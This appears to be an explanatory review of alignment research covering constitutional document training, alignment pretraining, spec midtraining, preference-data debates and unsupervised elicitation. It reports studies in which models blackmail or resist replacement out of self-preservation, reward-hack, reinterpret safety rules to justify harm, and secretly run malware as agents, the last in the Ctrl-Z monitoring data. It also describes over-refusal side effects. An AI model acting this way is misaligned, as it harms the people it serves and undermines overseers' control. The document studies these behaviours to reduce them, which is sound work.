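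Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions. The comparison between the two sets of honeypot transcripts supports this, but the rewriting result is harder to interpret, because the final step could improve an answer in many ways besides its reasoning. "Reasoning" here means the explanation in the visible reply, since they had turned off the model's extended thinking.

Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on advice that Claude Sonnet 4 had itself generated. So a model that sometimes chose blackmail could already write good advice against similar conduct, and training carried this over to its own actions. This looks like elicitation, but the good advice may not have come from pretraining alone, because the model had also been through post-training.

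### Documents about a constitution

If explanations help, a developer could teach a model the whole constitution as well as apply it to individual dilemmas. Anthropic did this with synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on AI-written texts that resemble pretraining documents, such as articles and podcast transcripts. Anthropic had studied the method since at least January 2025, when it tested whether documents that discuss reward hacking (getting a high reward without doing the task properly) make a model more likely to reward hack. Research it published in October 2025 found that such training sometimes, but not always, implants a genuine belief.

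For the constitution, Claude listed about a hundred types of document, divided them into several thousand subtypes, and drafted documents of each subtype. A new instance of Claude rewrote every draft, and a further step scored the rewrites and removed weak ones. Claude was instructed to use a range of tones, including criticism of the constitution, but any behaviour attributed to Claude had to conform to it.

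Models learned the constitution better from documents than from chats containing the same information. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model mostly learns facts from documents in pretraining and learns how to use those facts from chats. If a chat shows an assistant stating unfamiliar facts about itself, the model may learn that the assistant makes things up. On open-ended questions about values, documents had only a slight advantage.

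Training on a collection of over 300 million tokens, including some stories, reduced the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. With a greater emphasis on positive stories, the rate fell from 65% to 19%. These figures cover only blackmail, in models trained only on documents and a little chat data, so we can't compare them directly with those in the table. The rate was still falling as the collection grew to 350 million tokens.

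In one experiment, about 12,000 stories reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many showed an AI handling a difficult conversation and narrated how it set boundaries or coped with criticism. Kutasov and colleagues modelled these on good mental health, but don't know whether that mattered or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would have worked.

A model may learn to recite a constitution without following it. Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, which suggests they had done more than memorise it. But they still answered differently when asked what they thought than when asked what Claude thought, and this difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5.

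### What survives reinforcement learning

Further training could erase these gains. To test this, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a model in Claude's smaller Haiku class. One received only generic fine-tuning. The other three first trained on constitutional documents, then one trained on generic examples, one on examples of harmless behaviour, and one on questions about the model's values. All four then went through reinforcement learning in environments that rewarded harmlessness.

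The versions trained on documents kept their advantage, and Kutasov and colleagues report that the two kinds of training worked better together. This shows that the effect survives reinforcement learning with compatible rewards, but not what would happen if the rewards favoured misbehaviour. The researchers say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit badly designed rewards.

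A simple change also improved the reinforcement learning itself. When Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to ordinary harmful-request chats, behaviour on the honeypots improved faster, even though the tools were of no use for the requests.

### Changing the pretraining data

Claude's pretraining data is not public, so outsiders can't tell how much its texts about AI contributed to the original problem. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such texts by training models from scratch. Korbak and colleagues (2023) had already built human preferences into pretraining instead of leaving them for later.

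Tice and colleagues trained four models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens each. The first was trained on ordinary web data, and the second on the same data without most of the text about AI. For the other two, about 1% of the data was synthetic documents, which described AIs behaving badly for one model and behaving well for the other. They then asked each model to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in 4,174 scenarios. The synthetic documents covered situations from only some of these scenarios, so the rest show how far the documents' effect generalises.

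| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, covered situations | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI-related text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The documents about aligned AIs often described the tempting option and why the AI rejected it, whereas a model trained on filtered data would have seen few such decisions of any kind.

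All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary data. But this safety training dealt mainly with misuse and toxic content. Training that focused more on deception and power-seeking might have narrowed the gap.

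The results for bad examples fit the theory less well. The examples had no effect on the model's behaviour in situations the documents didn't cover, and after post-training the model that had seen them behaved better than the one trained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that represents it more clearly.

A developer can use the method without repeating pretraining. Adding 500 million tokens of good examples in the last 1% of training led to a misalignment rate of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% when about ten times as many were spread throughout training. Average performance on seven tests of general ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points. The alignment test was also simple, since the model chose between two options per question and didn't have to carry out the action.

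### A specification before the examples

Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) uses it to teach a model its specification, or "spec", the document that describes its intended behaviour, before showing it any examples of that behaviour.

In their simplest experiment, they fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the same conversations, in which the assistant preferred cream cheese to Brie and expressed similar tastes. They had first trained one copy on documents that attributed these preferences to a belief in affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to a fondness for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions. The conversations were compatible with both values, and the documents determined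 which one each model learned.

They then wrote a specification about self-preservation. It explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. After midtraining on documents about it, the models trained on short conversations and faced tests in which an email agent learns that it may be replaced:

| Training | Misalignment rate, Qwen2.5-32B | Misalignment rate, Qwen3-32B |
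|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

Neither documents nor conversations alone came close to this result. A model trained on 41 million tokens of documents needed 10 to 60 times fewer conversations to reach a given score. However, when Qwen3 trained on enough conversations with written-out reasoning, it did equally well without the documents. This specification also addressed the motives that the tests provoke, so the result is weaker evidence of broad generalisation than Kutasov and colleagues' results with a general constitution.

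Li and colleagues also found that adding an explanation to each of five rules improved behaviour, but so did adding detailed sub-rules of the same total length. Explanations worked better against one fault, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify harm. In Qwen2.5, explanations reduced the frequency of this fault from 20% to 2%, while sub-rules reduced it to 12%.

*Constitutional adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) stores the effect of constitutional documents in a small set of added weights or a steering vector. Developers can train these adapters on a base model, attach them to its post-trained version and adjust their strength during use. The adapters made models better at resisting attempts to provoke harmful answers, though the training data contained no harmful requests. Stronger settings also made the models less willing to help with harmless requests.

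### Tests by other researchers

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported much weaker results with a model similar to o4-mini. One copy trained on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' good examples, another on as many tokens of the bad ones, and a third on neither. All three then went through reasoning training without any safety training. The copies differed as expected on Tice and colleagues' own questions, though by less. On more realistic chat tests, the good and bad examples mostly had similar effects, and on agent tests the three copies averaged about the same score. The documents described fictional scenarios rather than a constitution, and the copies were not trained on examples of good conduct afterward, so the experiment did not test Anthropic's combination.

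Google DeepMind tried something closer to that combination on Gemini 3 Flash. Fine-tuning on conversations that displayed chosen traits improved results on all four safety tests, and documents about the traits helped on most of them. But for many weeks the team got no benefit from documents, which often damaged the model's general abilities. Early versions could list the desired traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation.

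Conflicting examples can also undo the effect, as Baines, Bostock and colleagues found in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026). Their models acted as dispatchers who choose a ship for a trade route. One model was trained on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter, then fine-tuned on 8,192 choices that suited both the charter and profit. When the two later conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. Changing 164 of the examples to favour profit reduced this to 13%, although the model still endorsed the charter when asked about it.

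The persona theory is consistent with this result. When training examples fit two characters equally well, the documents determine which one the model adopts, but even a few examples that fit only one character can outweigh many documents. Developers therefore can't rely on documents to protect a model from mistakes in the rest of its training.

Baines and colleagues also left two of the charter's seven rules out of the fine-tuning examples. Documents raised compliance with those two rules from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. They helped less when they described the rules without showing anyone following them.

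### The human judgement behind the documents

These methods need few new preference labels, but most of them depend on models that have already had alignment training. Claude wrote and revised the constitutional documents and the advice, and the rewriting step that mattered most relied on its judgement of what the constitution required. As with Constitutional AI, people supplied the principles and a trained model applied them. Other researchers can also use Claude's judgement to train their models. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes constitutional training for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b in which Claude models wrote the documents and judged the answers during reinforcement learning.

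Kutasov and colleagues' 14 million tokens of stories are an exception, because a base model wrote them with the constitution in its prompt. These stories are their best evidence for drawing on pretraining alone, since the model, given only a description of good conduct, wrote useful training data for itself or a similar model.

The strongest results also come from a developer studying its own models with its own tests. Claude Opus 4.5 never misbehaved on Anthropic's agentic misalignment tests, but Anthropic had also changed its rewards, environments and other data, so the result can't be attributed to documents and reasons alone. Kutasov and colleagues warn that other organisations may get different results.

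They also write that these methods don't replace good reinforcement learning. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that synthetic documents did not prevent emergent misalignment in models that had learned to exploit their rewards, and Tice and colleagues' pretraining method did not prevent emergent misalignment either. However, how much each stage contributes may differ between developers. Google DeepMind found that most of Gemini's safety-related behaviour came from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together, and little came from reinforcement learning.

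## The view that human feedback supplies what pretraining lacks

Nearly all the methods so far keep some human judgement, whether as written principles, a few thousand labels or a model that has already been through alignment training. Defenders of human feedback doubt that methods can use much less. Lambert argues in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that nobody can write down a function that captures what people value, and that preference data is a substitute so rich that it is hard to replace.

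### Choices that no text contains

A model can't work out from the web whether a bank wants its assistant to discuss a competitor's mortgages, because that is the bank's own decision. It also can't work out one user's taste in prose, or what to do in a situation too new for anyone to have written about. This limit also affected Internal Coherence Maximization, which did no better than chance at finding a preference for poems that mention the sun.

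Disputes raise a further problem, because someone has to have the right to settle them. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three reasons why a developer might train on an annotator's judgement:

- **Extension:** The annotator applies the developer's own preferences to cases that the developer has no time to judge.
- **Evidence:** The annotator knows something that the developer doesn't, such as whether a claim is true or what a community finds offensive.
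- **Authority:** The annotators represent the public and have some right to decide.

Suppose ten people judge whether a joke is offensive, and six say yes. If their job is to apply the developer's policy to new cases, the four who said no have probably misread the policy, and the label should be "offensive" unless the developer overrules the group. If their answers are evidence of what the community thinks, the best label is 60%, because the split is information about the community. If they have the authority to decide what counts as offensive, a majority vote may settle the matter, even for the four who disagreed.

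The strongest reason to involve people is that some judgements have authority because of who makes them, whether or not they are correct. Even a model that predicted people's votes perfectly could not replace the vote, just as an accurate opinion poll can't replace an election.

But ordinary RLHF rarely has this kind of authority. To have it, Coyne argues, the annotators would have to be representative of the population, and the developer would probably have to agree to be bound by their choices. For InstructGPT, OpenAI favoured annotators who agreed with its researchers at least 75% of the time, and the researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Coyne warns that a developer who presents such labels as the public's judgement appears to hand responsibility to the public but still controls the result.

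OpenAI also asked the annotators to check that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless. Coyne points out that the annotators could not tell from this whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own views, and thinks such confusion may partly explain why annotators so often disagree.

Supporters of elicitation can reply that people don't need to compare responses to make these choices. The bank can write down its rule, the user can state a preference in the prompt, and one sentence about the sun would have been enough for the poems. In Coyne's analysis of Constitutional AI, the principles express the developers' preferences, while the model uses what it learned in pretraining as evidence of what the words mean. In Collective Constitutional AI, a variant, a representative group chooses the principles, so a short text can convey even public authority.

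This reply works for rules that people can state in advance, but less well for disputes about how to apply them. A citizens' panel might agree that an assistant should avoid cruelty and still split six to four over whether a particular joke is cruel. If the model decides, it relies on what it learned from web text, and the panel has no say unless someone brings such cases back to it.

### Errors that only fresh outputs show

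Preference data is on-policy when the responses come from the model being trained, and off-policy when they come from elsewhere. Suppose training leads a model to start inventing citations. If it wasn't doing this when annotators made their comparisons, the pairs they compared contain no invented citations, so the labels don't penalize inventing them.

A fixed dataset can also lack good answers. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai et al., 2025) proves that DPO leaves the probability of an excellent answer unchanged if the data contains no such answer. This can't hold exactly in a real network, where training on one answer also affects others, but it shows why a developer can't rely on a fixed dataset to teach answers it doesn't contain.

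*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta, 2025) compared offline and online training on an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights. For ordinary requests, a reward model scored several responses, and the best and worst became a preference pair. For mathematics, a program checked the answers and paired a correct response with an incorrect one. The original model wrote all the responses for offline training, while the current model wrote new ones at every step of online training. The researchers also tested GRPO, an online method that rewards each response for beating the average of several responses to the same prompt.

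| Training | New copy of the model writes responses | AlpacaEval win rate | Math500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Offline DPO | never | 53.2% | 53.7% |
| Semi-online DPO | every 10 steps | 81.6% | 57.2% |
| Online DPO | every step | 83.1% | 58.7% |
| GRPO | every step | 75.2% | 58.1% |

GPT-4 judged the AlpacaEval responses. With GPT-4o as the judge, online DPO still beat offline DPO by 60.1% to 38.3%. Updating every ten steps worked nearly as well as updating at every step. This would help if people had to supply the labels, since they can't label responses as fast as a training run needs them.

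In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tested whether online training does better simply because it covers more varied or better responses. Using small models and four preference datasets, they shuffled all the response pairs from an online run and trained another model on them offline. On most of the datasets, this model did little better than one given ordinary offline training, even though it had the same data as the online model. Training offline on pairs written by the final online model, which was much stronger, helped only slightly. A model apparently learns most from feedback on what it currently tends to write. Offline training also made models better at identifying the preferred response in a stored pair, but worse at writing responses.

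Supporters of elicitation can point out that no person judged any of these new responses. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, the online and offline methods started from the same labelled pairs, and a preference model fitted to those pairs judged the new responses. Lanchantin and colleagues used an existing reward model and an answer checker, and with Spread Preference Annotation (SPA) the model judges its own responses. The results therefore show that feedback on current outputs is valuable, but they don't show that it has to come from people.

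However, the preference model in Tang and colleagues' experiment became less accurate as the language model moved away from the original pairs. The language model's performance peaked and then fell. New human labels might have corrected the preference model at that point, but so might a stronger AI judge.

Fresh responses aren't always the better choice, either. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three models for one round of DPO on either ready-made or fresh pairs, with the same AI judge labelling both. These were their win rates on AlpacaEval, adjusted for length:

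| Model | Before DPO | Ready-made pairs | Fresh pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

After a first round on ready-made pairs, Zephyr reached 33.3% when the second round used fresh pairs, but only 23.8% when it used more ready-made ones. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model first needs varied responses to learn the preferences, and later benefits more from high-quality ones. A developer who paid people from the start to compare a weak model's outputs could therefore waste much of the money.

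### Judging better than one can write

People may recognise a good sonnet even if they could never write one. Many of the researchers who developed Llama 2 initially preferred demonstrations because each one gives the model more to learn from. But a model trained on demonstrations also imitates the careless ones, and it can't perform better than the best annotators. When the model writes the responses, it may try something that no annotator would have written, and people can still tell that it is better. Touvron and colleagues suggest that RLHF is the fundamental reason language models now write better than human annotators on some tasks.

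Training on ready-made comparisons can leave the ceiling in place. Pan and colleagues show that if the rejected responses come from the starting model and β is 1, the ideal result of DPO is a model that writes just like the chosen responses. To exceed that ceiling, a model has to produce new responses, and someone or something has to pick the best.

Supporters of elicitation can answer that the starting model was already able to write those better responses. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, show how to predict the most that training can improve the average reward, using only responses from the starting model. If the responses to a prompt have rewards r₁, r₂ and so on up to rₙ, and β is the strength of the drift penalty, the estimate is

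largest gain = [Σ rᵢ exp(rᵢ/β)] / [Σ exp(rᵢ/β)] − (Σ rᵢ) / n

In the earlier example, a model wrote a good answer 10% of the time, and RLHF with β at 0.5 raised that to 45%. If a good answer scores 1 and a bad one 0, the average reward rises from 0.10 to 0.45, so the largest gain is about 0.35.

The researchers compared this limit with best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the starting model and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing any weights. On safety and summarisation, best-of-N came close to the limit, while the reinforcement learning methods PPO and GRPO fell well short.

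But something still has to supply the scores. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove that errors in a learned reward widen the gap between the actual and ideal results, especially when the drift penalty is weak. A model may be able to write an excellent answer but not recognise it as the best, so people may still be needed to judge the answers.

Choosing among a model's answers also works only if good ones turn up often enough. A model that writes a good answer 10% of the time has an 81% chance of writing at least one in 16 attempts. If it writes one only once in 10,000 attempts, the chance falls to 0.16%. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) gives mathematical proofs as an example, since a model is unlikely to hit on a new and correct proof by chance. It proposes encouraging novel responses during training, with feedback from either people or AI.

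Recent accounts of post-training don't show how much human comparisons still contribute. In early 2025, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that all the leading laboratories still used human data for parts of post-training and evaluation, but that AI could replace it at most stages with good enough results. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, he writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. As of 2026, no developer of an open model had released all of its human preference data along with its collection methods. Lambert adds that much of the other human work now goes into writing prompts and difficult tasks.

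This argument doesn't fit mathematics well, because a program can check answers in place of a human. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiment, answer checking alone raised accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 58.7%. The assistant that Wen and colleagues trained without human labels did better than its human-supervised counterpart on chat, but worse on mathematics and coding. This is unexpected, because one would expect human preferences to matter most for open-ended writing, which a program can't check as easily.

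### What more pairs add

Defenders of human feedback also argue that developers have used it wastefully, and that better methods would need far less. There is certainly room for improvement, because adding more preference pairs doesn't reliably produce a better model. In *Optimizing LLMs with Direct Preferences*, Bernardelle and Demartini (2024) trained a Mistral model with DPO on between 20% and 100% of about 67,000 pairs, repeating each test three times. They measured the trained model's win percentage minus its loss percentage against the starting model. More data generally helped, but the average dipped at 60% of the data, and in one of the three runs the results changed quite differently as data was added.

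The variety of the training data mattered more than its size. Training on pairs from all three datasets together gave a peak improvement of 19.1 points. Training on any one of them gave a peak improvement of between 7.5 and 8.5 points, even though one had about 6,000 training pairs and another about 51,000. Most of the pairs came from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the labels, so the results might differ with human preferences.

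*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) cites Hou and colleagues (2024), who found that large increases in preference data brought only insignificant gains with current RLHF methods. But Llama 2's reward models kept improving with each new batch of preference data. Both findings can be true, because a reward model may become more accurate without making the language model much better.

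Developers can also select pairs by quality. Pan and colleagues found that DPO's results consistently improved when they used better chosen responses and kept the rejected ones fixed, but changed little when they varied only the rejected responses. They conclude that pairs with a wide gap in quality, which some researchers recommend, help mainly because their chosen responses tend to be better.

Their analysis also gives some support to the view that a few examples are enough. If the chosen responses stay fixed while the model keeps generating new rejected ones, DPO is essentially supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. A developer who already has excellent answers may therefore gain little from asking people to compare them with worse ones.

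### Letting uncertainty choose the pairs

Another way to save labels is to ask people only about pairs whose outcome the reward model can't yet predict. Asghari and colleagues tried this at Google DeepMind with a Gemma model of 9 billion weights:

1. The language model writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts, which makes 120 possible pairs per prompt.
2. A hundred versions of the reward model predict which response in each pair people would prefer. They share one large network, but each has its own small final section with different random starting weights.
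3. For each prompt, an annotator judges the pair on which the versions' predictions vary most.
4. The new choices update the reward model and its versions, and then the language model, before the next 64 prompts.

The versions tend to agree where earlier labels have settled the matter, and to disagree where their random starting weights still make a difference. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The table shows three possible pairs, with invented predictions from four versions of the reward model:

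| Pair of responses | Predicted chance that people prefer the first | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Positive" and "Positive sentiment" | 0.50, 0.52, 0.48, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.0002 |
| "Positive" and a string of random letters | 0.97, 0.95, 0.96, 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.0001 |
| "Positive" and "Neutral" | 0.90, 0.20, 0.70, 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.0819 |

The variance is the average squared distance of the predictions from their mean. The predictions for the first and third pairs both average close to even odds. But all four versions give the first pair roughly even odds, so a label for it would add almost no information. Their predictions for the third pair differ, so the method sends that pair to the annotator.

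This method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match ordinary offline RLHF with 200,000. At Lambert's prices, the labels would cost at most $100,000–400,000 instead of $1–4 million. Asghari and colleagues report that earlier methods of this kind had reduced the number of labels by a factor of two to five.

Choosing better pairs accounts for only part of the saving. The method also updates both models after every batch and adds a small positive constant to the training signal. The constant prevented a collapse the researchers had seen with earlier online methods. A version with these two features but randomly chosen pairs also did much better than offline RLHF.

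The researchers also predict a thousandfold saving, with one million choices matching a billion under offline RLHF. This is an extrapolation, since they had only 200,000 training prompts. They fitted each method's win rate to the curve

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

where n is the number of choices and a and b are constants. Small errors in b make a large difference over such distances. For a given a, reaching a win rate of 80% takes about 9,500 × a choices if b is 0.10, but only about 2,100 × a if b is 0.12. A billion choices is also 5,000 times as many as the experiment could have used.

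Even the tenfold saving comes from a simulation. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback made all the choices, and the same model scored the results. Real annotators might find the selected pairs unusually difficult and make more mistakes on them. They would also have to make the 20,000 choices in batches of 64, so training would pause for labels more than 300 times. Under the typical contract that Lambert describes, labels arrive once a week.

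Supporters of elicitation can accept most of this. RLHF with 20,000 well-chosen labels is much closer in label count to SPA, which started from 2,000, than to Llama 2, which used 1.4 million comparisons. The simulation also supports their case, because a model trained on earlier human feedback supplied every new judgement. The two sides still disagree about who should label the uncertain pairs. A model's own labels are likely to be least reliable there, so those are the pairs worth paying people to label, unless a stronger model can judge them.

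## Whether the model finds the concept people want

A pretrained model may well have learned what people mean by a true or harmless answer, but a method that works without labels could still settle on another concept and train the model on that. Wen and colleagues built a test that their own method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), was bound to fail for this reason. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems, and the only poem in each pair that mentioned the sun counted as the better one. A Llama base model with 70 billion weights was then asked only which poem in each pair was better. ICM searches for labels that predict one another, and the labels it found here matched this preference no better than chance.

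The model could surely recognise a poem about the sun. But it had not learned to associate the sun with good poems, so nothing led ICM to choose that concept over rhyme or imagery. Somebody who wants such poems can solve this by saying so in the description. It is more worrying if the description names the right concept, the model has learned it, and the method still picks a different one.

### Why consistency doesn't single out truth

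Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) fits a probe to a model's activations so that a statement and its negation get confident, opposite answers. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can meet this requirement perfectly. Take the property of containing an even number of words. Suppose that for questions with this property, a probe gives the "yes" text a probability of 1 and the "no" text a probability of 0, and that it does the reverse for all other questions. The CCS loss in the two cases is

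[1 − (1 − 0)]² + min(1, 0)² = 0

[0 − (1 − 1)]² + min(0, 1)² = 0

No probe can do better than zero, yet this one's answers have nothing to do with whether cats are mammals.

A second theorem, for a slightly corrected version of the loss, shows that for any probe and any pattern of answers, there is a probe with the same loss that gives those answers. This is because swapping the probabilities of the "yes" and "no" texts for a question reverses the answer without changing the loss, and one can do this for any set of questions.

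The proofs don't show that training will find such a probe, or even that a simple probe could express it. To see what happens in practice, the researchers ran positive and negative film reviews through Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS and two simpler methods sorted the reviews well without these words, but adding them reduced accuracy to 50%, which is chance. The simpler methods sorted the prompts by the added word instead, and so did many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy.

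Real data rarely contains anything so crude, so the next prompts included the opinion of Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies. Her opinions were random, but the methods mostly reported them instead of the sentiment of the review. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice. In a subtler version, the task was to identify the topic of a text. Alice gave no opinion on that text, but the prompt showed that she gave wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave the wrong answer for companies and did well on everything else. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting values, so chance would have decided whether a developer who trained a single one got Alice's view or the correct one. The simpler methods mostly avoided this mistake.

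A probe trained on correct labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the activations still contained the right answer. The unsupervised methods missed it because something else was more prominent.

Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as a stricter test of consistency, meant to exclude Alice. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that any consistency test will be enough. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and a capable model can presumably make each set of beliefs consistent. Collin Burns, who led the work on CCS, had suggested that there would be few enough of these sets to list and check. Nobody has counted them for a large model, so whether he is right remains a matter of judgement. ICM does have one advantage over CCS, because its prompt names the concept it should look for.

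### Concepts more salient than truth

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether naming the concept is enough for the model to find it. They also tested two other conditions common outside benchmarks: unbalanced data and questions without a definite answer.

They compared several methods. One was bootstrapping, the stand-in for ICM that uses less compute and puts a model's own earlier labels in its prompt. The probes included CCS and principal component analysis (PCA), which takes the direction in which the activations vary most. The researchers also trained an "easy-to-hard" probe with correct labels on a very easy task (comparing the sizes of two numbers), hoping it would also work on harder ones. They didn't test fine-tuning.

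For the first challenge, the researchers used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and the mathematics problems of GSM8K. The model saw one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem and had to identify the correct one. In one version, the prompt also gave a professor's answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. When the researchers instead added punctuation to one of the solutions, most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy, and when they changed the tense, most stayed within 2. Irrelevant features evidently lower accuracy only if the model treats them as important.

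The test with political statements was closer to a real use. It used LIAR, a set of statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, each labeled for both accuracy and political leaning, which are unrelated in this data. Every method's answers correctly matched political leaning better than accuracy when the prompt was about whether a statement was left-wing, but nearly every method's answers still did so when the prompt was about whether it was factually correct. A developer who used those answers as labels to train a model for truthfulness would have trained it to favor one political side.

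Comments from news sites gave a similar result. When the prompt asked which comments were sexually explicit, the labels from every method except bootstrapping matched toxicity about as well as, or better than, they matched explicitness. But bootstrapping failed on the political statements, so no method was reliable on both datasets.

### Unbalanced data

CCS removes the difference between "yes" and "no" by subtracting averages, which works if about half of the statements are true. If all of them are true, every "yes" text is true and every "no" text is false, so subtracting the averages should also remove the difference between true and false.

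Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct solutions in the GSM8K training set from 0% to 100%. As expected, CCS and PCA did much worse with only correct solutions than with balanced data. With only incorrect solutions, they did at least as well as with balanced data, which the researchers found surprising and didn't explain.

Developers are most likely to meet unbalanced data when they look for rare failures. The second dataset, Ctrl-Z, contains sequences of ten commands that an AI agent ran on a computer. In some, the agent secretly downloaded and ran malicious software. A method's score was how often it ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe on the 70-billion-weight Llama scored above 0.75, reaching 0.87. The same method scored only 0.67 on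 the smaller Llama, where CCS could reach 0.75 with balanced data. The imbalance couldn't affect the easy-to-hard probe, because it trains on number comparisons instead of the unbalanced data.

In their blog post on the project, Canavan and colleagues say that the unsupervised methods did badly even when the Ctrl-Z data was balanced, partly because of salient features such as length. The dataset could also make detection look easier than it is. A weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but none in the malicious ones, so a method could score well by recognising that model's style.

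### Questions without an answer

A method that looks for true statements should give middling scores to claims that are neither true nor false. To test this, Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as the view that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental to personal liberty. They had a language model remove from the opinions anything that could be objectively right or wrong. Ideally, the 70-billion-parameter Llama would score correct solutions very high, incorrect ones very low and opinions in between.

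Their measure of this compares how widely the scores spread:

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(X)

Here Var(G) is the variance of the scores for mathematics, and Var(X) is the variance of all scores in an equal mixture of mathematics and politics. Suppose half the mathematics scores are 1 and half are −1, so their variance is 1. If the political scores are close to 0, with a variance of 0.04, the mixture has a variance of 0.52 and the relative confidence is 0.5 / 0.52, or 96%. If the political scores are also half 1 and half −1, the relative confidence falls to 50%.

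Some methods sorted the mathematics well, scoring above 0.8 on the same ranking measure as for Ctrl-Z. But none of the methods without labels for the task reached a relative confidence of 60%. CCS mostly learned to tell mathematics from politics. Bootstrapping was good at mathematics, but according to Canavan and colleagues, it marked every politically liberal answer as correct. The model had been asked only whether each claim was correct, so it confidently judged political opinions by its own standard.

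The researchers admit that this mixture is artificial, and CCS went wrong because the two kinds of text differ so much. The bootstrapping result doesn't depend on that difference in the same way. It is also more relevant to alignment, because many questions about how an assistant should behave are closer to political opinions than to arithmetic.

### Combining methods and adding easy labels

Canavan and colleagues had hoped to do better by combining methods. An unsupervised method finds concepts that are salient in the right data, and easy labels could exclude those unrelated to truth. They trained a probe on the CCS loss and labelled number comparisons at the same time.

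They also built ensembles of 128 or 256 probes, hoping that at least some would find the right concept. In one version, each probe counted positively if it agreed with the ensemble so far on more than half of the examples, and negatively otherwise. In another, they gave the most weight to the probes that did best on the number comparisons.

These combinations sometimes helped, but not reliably. Ensembles of PCA probes were the only methods that followed accuracy rather than political leaning on LIAR, but they failed on the news comments. Scaling the probes so that each had equal influence made the ensembles worse in the test with the professor. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* proposes normalising activations in separate clusters to suppress salient distractions, but this correction brought no appreciable improvement in that test either.

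The number comparisons may have been the wrong kind of examples to use. None of them is left-wing or right-wing, so their labels don't train a probe to ignore the political leaning of political statements.

### Whose values are salient

The results so far concern truth, where the concept a label-free method finds can be plainly wrong. Applied to values, such a method could find a sensible concept that only some of the people affected share.

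*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) makes the best case that pretraining supplies widely shared values. It applied ICM to two Llama 3.1 models, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 13B. Its first benchmark, Norm Bank, contains crowd workers' judgements of everyday moral claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice." On a sample of 2,024 judgements, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate for every model. They were more accurate than the answers of the models' post-trained chat versions, even when those had many human-labelled examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning on ICM's labels worked slightly better than fine-tuning on human labels for three of the four models.

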